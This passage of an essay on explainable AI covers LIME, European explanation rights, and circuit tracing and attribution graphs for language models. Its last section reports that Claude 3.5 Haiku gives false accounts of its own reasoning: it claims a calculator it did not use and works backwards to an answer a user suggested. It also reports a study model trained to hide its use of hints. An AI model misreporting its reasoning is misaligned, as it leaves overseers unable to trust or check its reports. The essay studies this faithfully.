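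Hatherley and colleagues also report unfavourable results. In one study, meaningless explanations produced about as much trust as genuine ones. In others, explanations made people more likely to defer to the machine, or made people and AI perform worse together than they did without explanations. So the premise holds only in some settings, and nobody can assume it holds for a new hospital system without a trial. To reduce the risks, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors reach their own judgment, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the system's recommendation and explanation.

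They also ask why we should hold these explanations to a higher standard than doctors' own, which can also be biased and encourage overconfidence. One answer, from *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, is that people who give a reason for a decision tend to regulate their later decisions by it. A doctor who says she ordered a scan because of a persistent cough puts herself under some pressure to order one for the next patient with such a cough. A LIME report has no effect on what the network does next, so patients have less reason to rely on it as a guide to future decisions.

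### Relying on a track record

If a doctor mainly wants to know whether a model's diagnosis is right, the model's good track record might be enough. Philosophers who take this view are called reliabilists. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that doctors can be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose that a reliable system recommends, even if nobody can explain the recommendation. To count as reliable in their sense, a system must score well in tests, its developers must build and maintain it properly, and its outputs must make sense as evidence. A system that rated people's criminality from their faces would fail the last requirement, however well it did in tests.

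Alex London adds that medicine has often lacked a theory of why its treatments work. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades, although researchers still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients will go undiagnosed. Maya Krishnan argues that we don't need explanations to detect discrimination either, because we can compare a system's outcomes for different groups.

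Buijsman objects that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions, because people usually decide whether to follow it. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then could revise their judgments after seeing the answers of a system that was 86 per cent accurate. They were right 53.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for people without the system, because they kept their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with it. People can also rely on a system too much. In a study of 181 recruiters, those with an 85 per cent accurate assistant made worse choices than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

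Reliabilists can accept these results and measure the track record of doctors and the system together. They favour explanations only if they improve that record. Buijsman admits that the usual lists of important features barely improve it, although explanations designed to make a particular output easier to check helped in a few studies. He proposes giving AI a supporting role, so that people still make the decision and can explain it without referring to the system. For example, a bank could use software to find missing documents and leave the verdict to a loan officer.

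A track record is also evidence only about conditions similar to those it came from, as the X-ray networks that failed at new hospitals showed. And it is little help to the rejected applicant. Even if the bank's network is right about 95 per cent of applicants, the applicant cannot tell from that figure whether they are among the other 5 per cent, or what they could do about it.

### What European law requires

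The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. In 2018, Rudin complained that it was unclear whether this information had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, partly answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

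A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as a poor risk. The firm behind the assessment told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand her score. When she tried to enforce the court's decision, an expert advised a second court that she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores so that she could check the calculation.

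In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. According to the Court's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

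Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and extends to decisions in which a person acts on the system's output. Under the Act as passed in 2024, the right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is not among those rules, but unlike the GDPR right it depends on the classification, so an applicant who wants to use it has to check whether a postponement applies.

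A LIME output on its own would probably not satisfy the GDPR. It usually names only a few features, so it does not show which data the bank used. Its weights belong to a second model, which the bank did not use to assess the application. The Austrian customer had also received a statement about weights, but it did not tell her how they produced her score.

The bank could do better by listing all the data the network used and adding results from testing changes on the network, such as "with an ordinary amount of debt, you would have got the loan". The Court of Justice did not have to decide whether a few tested changes amount to a description of the "principles actually applied" by a deep network. A bank with a short scoring formula would avoid this question, though it would still have to explain the formula in plain language. Article 86 looks easier to satisfy, since a list of the main factors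 comes close to what it requires, provided the bank has checked that those factors made a difference.

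## Explanation models for large language models

A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, predicts how a text continues. LIME can explain such a prediction by deleting words and watching the output change. For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". LIME would probably show that "capital" and "Dallas" matter, but it could not show whether the model gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin or has memorized the answer. To find that out, researchers need an explanation model of what happens inside the network.

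### Swapping parts of the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe Anthropic's method in *Circuit Tracing*. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. MLP layers, built from units like those in the loan network, process the information at each token. Many of these units respond to several unrelated things, so a reader learns little from a list of the active ones.

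Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers. Its units are called features, though they are internal to the network, unlike the input features in a LIME report. Each one reads the model's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimizes:

Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

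Here y is the real output of an MLP layer, ŷ is the transcoder's approximation of it, and the sum covers all the layers. Like LIME's, this formula trades fit against simplicity. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The researchers left out easy prompts, on which the original's confidence was above 80 per cent. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but its prompts came from one narrow kind of task, so the two figures are not comparable.

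To explain the original model's output on a single prompt, the researchers then correct the replacement. At each layer they add back the transcoder's error, and they copy the attention patterns from the original. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the agreement is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

Finally, the researchers draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are tokens, active features, errors and possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting them, and the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, because nobody knows what produced the errors.

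Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. Suppose an output gets 80 per cent of its input from features and 20 per cent from errors, and those features get 80 per cent of theirs from the prompt's tokens and 20 per cent from errors. The completeness score is 0.8, because that is the explained share at each step. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, because only that share of the influence can be traced back to the prompt. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reaches replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on two small models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for a newer transcoder design, averaged over 100 prompts.

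### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt. After grouping related features by hand, they found that features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital. Both groups then feed into features that favour "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

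These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "name a capital" features, it gave answers that were not capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, noted which features stood for California, and put those in place of the Texas features while running the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento".

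That last result is hard to explain if the model had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin. But the tests are coarse, because the researchers suppress whole groups of features at once, often by pushing them to the opposite of their normal value. The procedure also guarantees some of the agreement in advance, because it holds part of the network fixed while making the change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's answers.

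Broader checks gave mixed results. In the 2025 methods paper, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. When the researchers disturbed the original model and the corrected replacement model in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers.

The Dallas prompt is also a success that the researchers chose to show. They report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They copied the attention patterns from the original model, so the graphs could not explain those patterns. When the model was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it answered "B" because of features marking B as the correct option, but not how it had picked out 1945. Anthropic's researchers have since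 extended the graphs to cover attention.

### What changes in comparison with LIME

LIME needs only a network's scores, so an outsider can use it on a model that a company keeps secret. Circuit tracing needs the weights, and training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but the method can identify intermediate steps such as Texas, which a list of input words would leave out. The transcoder also has to match the original at every layer, whereas LIME's linear model has to match only the final score. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares matching every layer to requiring two sorting programs to have the same memory contents after every step, which leaves little room for them to work differently.

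A second advantage is that the error nodes in an attribution graph show where in the computation the explanation is incomplete, whereas LIME's R² is a single number for the whole fit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) provides a good test of this, in which researchers changed a single fact stored in a language model and kept the old transcoder. The replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact but hardly changed on prompts about related facts, so the errors had grown where the explanation was out of date. The less strict completeness score fell by only about 0.06, so a user who looked only at that score might have missed the change.

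LIME alters inputs to build its explanation but does not test the explanation afterwards. In circuit tracing, researchers derive a prediction from the graph and test it in the original model, much as the bank rescores an application to check a LIME weight.

These differences strengthen part of Fleisher's argument. Knoks and Raleigh objected that LIME's users, unlike physicists, cannot tell what a simple model has left out. Error nodes partly answer that objection because they show how much is missing and where, even when the method fails. For an oddly spelled request that Haiku refused, almost every node on the misspelled words was an error node, so readers could see that the graph was not an explanation.

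It is harder to claim that these explanation models are simple. An attribution graph can have millions of arrows before pruning. For one prompt about an acronym, the completeness score fell from 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 for the default version with 55. Lindsey and colleagues reduced such graphs to diagrams with a handful of boxes, which they call subjective simplifications. These diagrams have no error node for what the researchers chose to leave out or labelled wrongly. Ameisen and colleagues admit to many labelling mistakes even for addition, where they could check each feature against every sum of two numbers below 100. For example, they mistook a feature that detects the addition of a 6 and a 9 for one that detects any sum ending in 5.

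### Matching outputs with the wrong steps

An attribution graph is supposed to show the steps a network takes, which is more than a LIME report is meant to do. LIME's linear model works differently from the network, but that is harmless if the applicant only wants to know the effect of clearing a debt. If the replacement model behind an attribution graph takes different steps from the network, the graph is wrong about what it is meant to explain. The error nodes may not reveal this, because they record differences in output.

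Olah built an example small enough to check. The original network computes the absolute value of every number in a list, using two units for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on random lists learns the same units. But when one particular list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, made up 5 per cent of the training data, the transcoder also learned a unit that detected this list and produced the whole output by itself. The penalty for active features encourages this, since one active unit can replace three.

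The original has no such unit and treats every number separately. In the transcoder, the first output for this list also depends on the second and third inputs, so anyone who relied on it would mispredict how the original responds to changes in the list. Olah presents the result as preliminary and warns that a model whose mechanism differs from the original's may also behave differently on unfamiliar data. Friedman and co-authors found that other simplified models failed in this way, matching the originals on familiar data but not on new data. A replacement score measured on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence of how well the replacement matches the original on unusual text. In Olah's example, training the transcoder to match the original's slopes as well as its outputs removed the false unit.

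Tests on inputs cannot always reveal the problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a two-layer network with four yes/no inputs, which outputs yes if exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they know that the first layer checks each pair and the second combines the results. Their cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. But it used no second-layer features and went straight from the inputs to the answer, like a lookup table, leaving out a step the original network needs.

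No combination of the four inputs can reveal this mistake, but deleting the second-layer unit from the original network does, because the network then stops giving the right answers. Access to the network's internals can therefore reveal an error that LIME's kind of testing would miss, but it does not prevent the error. Once a feature is active, letting it contribute to later layers adds little to the penalty, so training favors the shortcut.

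There were signs of the same shortcut in Gemma 2, a language model from Google. With a cross-layer transcoder, almost all the influence on the output appeared to come from features in the first two layers, whereas with a separate transcoder for each layer, it appeared to be spread fairly evenly through the network. If both results are meant to show where the computation happens, at least one must be misleading, but nobody knows the true circuit of a real language model well enough to say which.

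### Several accounts of one network

LIME's disagreements with other methods were often harmless, because the methods addressed different questions. Two circuits proposed as the steps of the same computation are more likely to be competing explanations. *Poking and editing the circuits* describes a small network with two candidate circuits that output tests could not distinguish. Some other candidates matched the network in one domain but not in another. The project then turned to interventions to choose between the candidates.

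Searching for a small circuit can also create one that the network never learned. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* cites earlier work in which researchers pruned untrained networks with random weights and obtained parts that performed well on image tasks. A circuit's good performance may therefore come from the search itself.

Páez's argument from the Rashomon effect is stronger here than it was for LIME, where altering one application could be enough to decide between debt and income. A single test rarely decides between rival explanations of a language model, partly because many behaviours have several redundant routes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. It recommends checking whether a circuit's parts are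 necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether the same circuit appears with different random seeds. But researchers can still test rival explanations on the original network, and more than one may be true, as with the Texas route and the shortcut.

Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire thinks that researchers were wrong to build a second model. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that the network's own units are mostly readable. He bases this on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese language model, in which he counted each unit's positive and negative activity separately. He estimates that about 90 per cent of the units have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, reach a similar conclusion in *Neurons as an Interpretable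 Basis*.

If Cammarata is right, explanations could refer to the original model's real parts, and we would no longer have to worry that a replacement model follows different steps. However, as he acknowledges, the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Readable units also wouldn't make the whole network readable, because someone would still have to select a few of the many active units, summarize how they interact, and decide what to leave out.

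The largest interpretability teams have lowered their goals. Google DeepMind's researchers announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that they had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Neither change refutes Fleisher's defence of partial understanding, but both suggest that a complete account of a large language model is not close.

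### What a model writes about itself

Unlike a loan network, a language model can also generate a written explanation of its answers. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens.

The attribution graph instead showed two parallel paths. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, and the graph showed no sign of carrying. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the right tens digit but ends as 9 + 9 would. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is incomplete.

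Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to add, by imitating explanations in its training texts, most of which describe the method people learn at school. This closely resembles the stocking experiment. The explanation is plausible but false, and an outsider who had never seen the model would have guessed the same. Carrying the 1 is a valid way to reach 95, so the explanation justifies the answer, but it doesn't describe how the model reached it.

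Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This visible reasoning differs from an explanation after the fact, because later words depend on earlier ones and the reasoning can help to produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues compared three cases:

| Problem | What Haiku wrote | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of 0.64 | a calculation | the model did compute the root of 64 |
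| Cosine of 23,423 | that it had used a calculator | no calculation, apparently a guess |
| The same cosine, after the user suggested a final answer of 4 | a calculation giving 0.8 | the model worked backwards from 4 |

In the last case, the next step was to multiply by 5, so the model needed 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8 to reach the user's answer. The researchers confirmed this by suggesting other answers. Haiku's reasoning about the cosine consistently arrived at the suggested number, while the root of 64 always came out as 8. This test changed only the prompt and, like the bank's rescoring, exposed a false reason without anyone looking inside the network.

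Visible reasoning can also be fluent yet omit the factor that determined the answer. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar studied a small model that they had trained to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. It answered 98 per cent of questions correctly with hints and 38 per cent without them, but its written reasoning never mentioned a hint. Because the model was trained to behave this way, the result does not show how often other models do so.

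Written reasoning may also cover less of a model's work than it used to. Lindsey reported in a December 2026 update that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If so, even a correct record of the written steps would explain only part of how the model reached its answer.

Self-explanations can still be informative. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence that language models can report on some of their internal states. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) concludes that Claude can report on a small set of its internal representations, while much more processing happens automatically. If so, we should expect a model to describe some of its steps correctly and fill in the rest based on what explanations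 usually look like, roughly as Nisbett and Wilson believed people do.

Haiku's account of its addition is therefore closer to human rationalization than anything LIME produces. LIME's weights depend on tests of the network, whereas Haiku would probably have described carrying the 1 whatever method it had used. The cosine reasoning resembles a different human habit, starting from a conclusion and looking for steps that lead to it. The square root example shows that visible reasoning can also be accurate. All three read equally well, so to tell which kind they have been given, a user has to change something in the prompt and see whether the answer changes accordingly.
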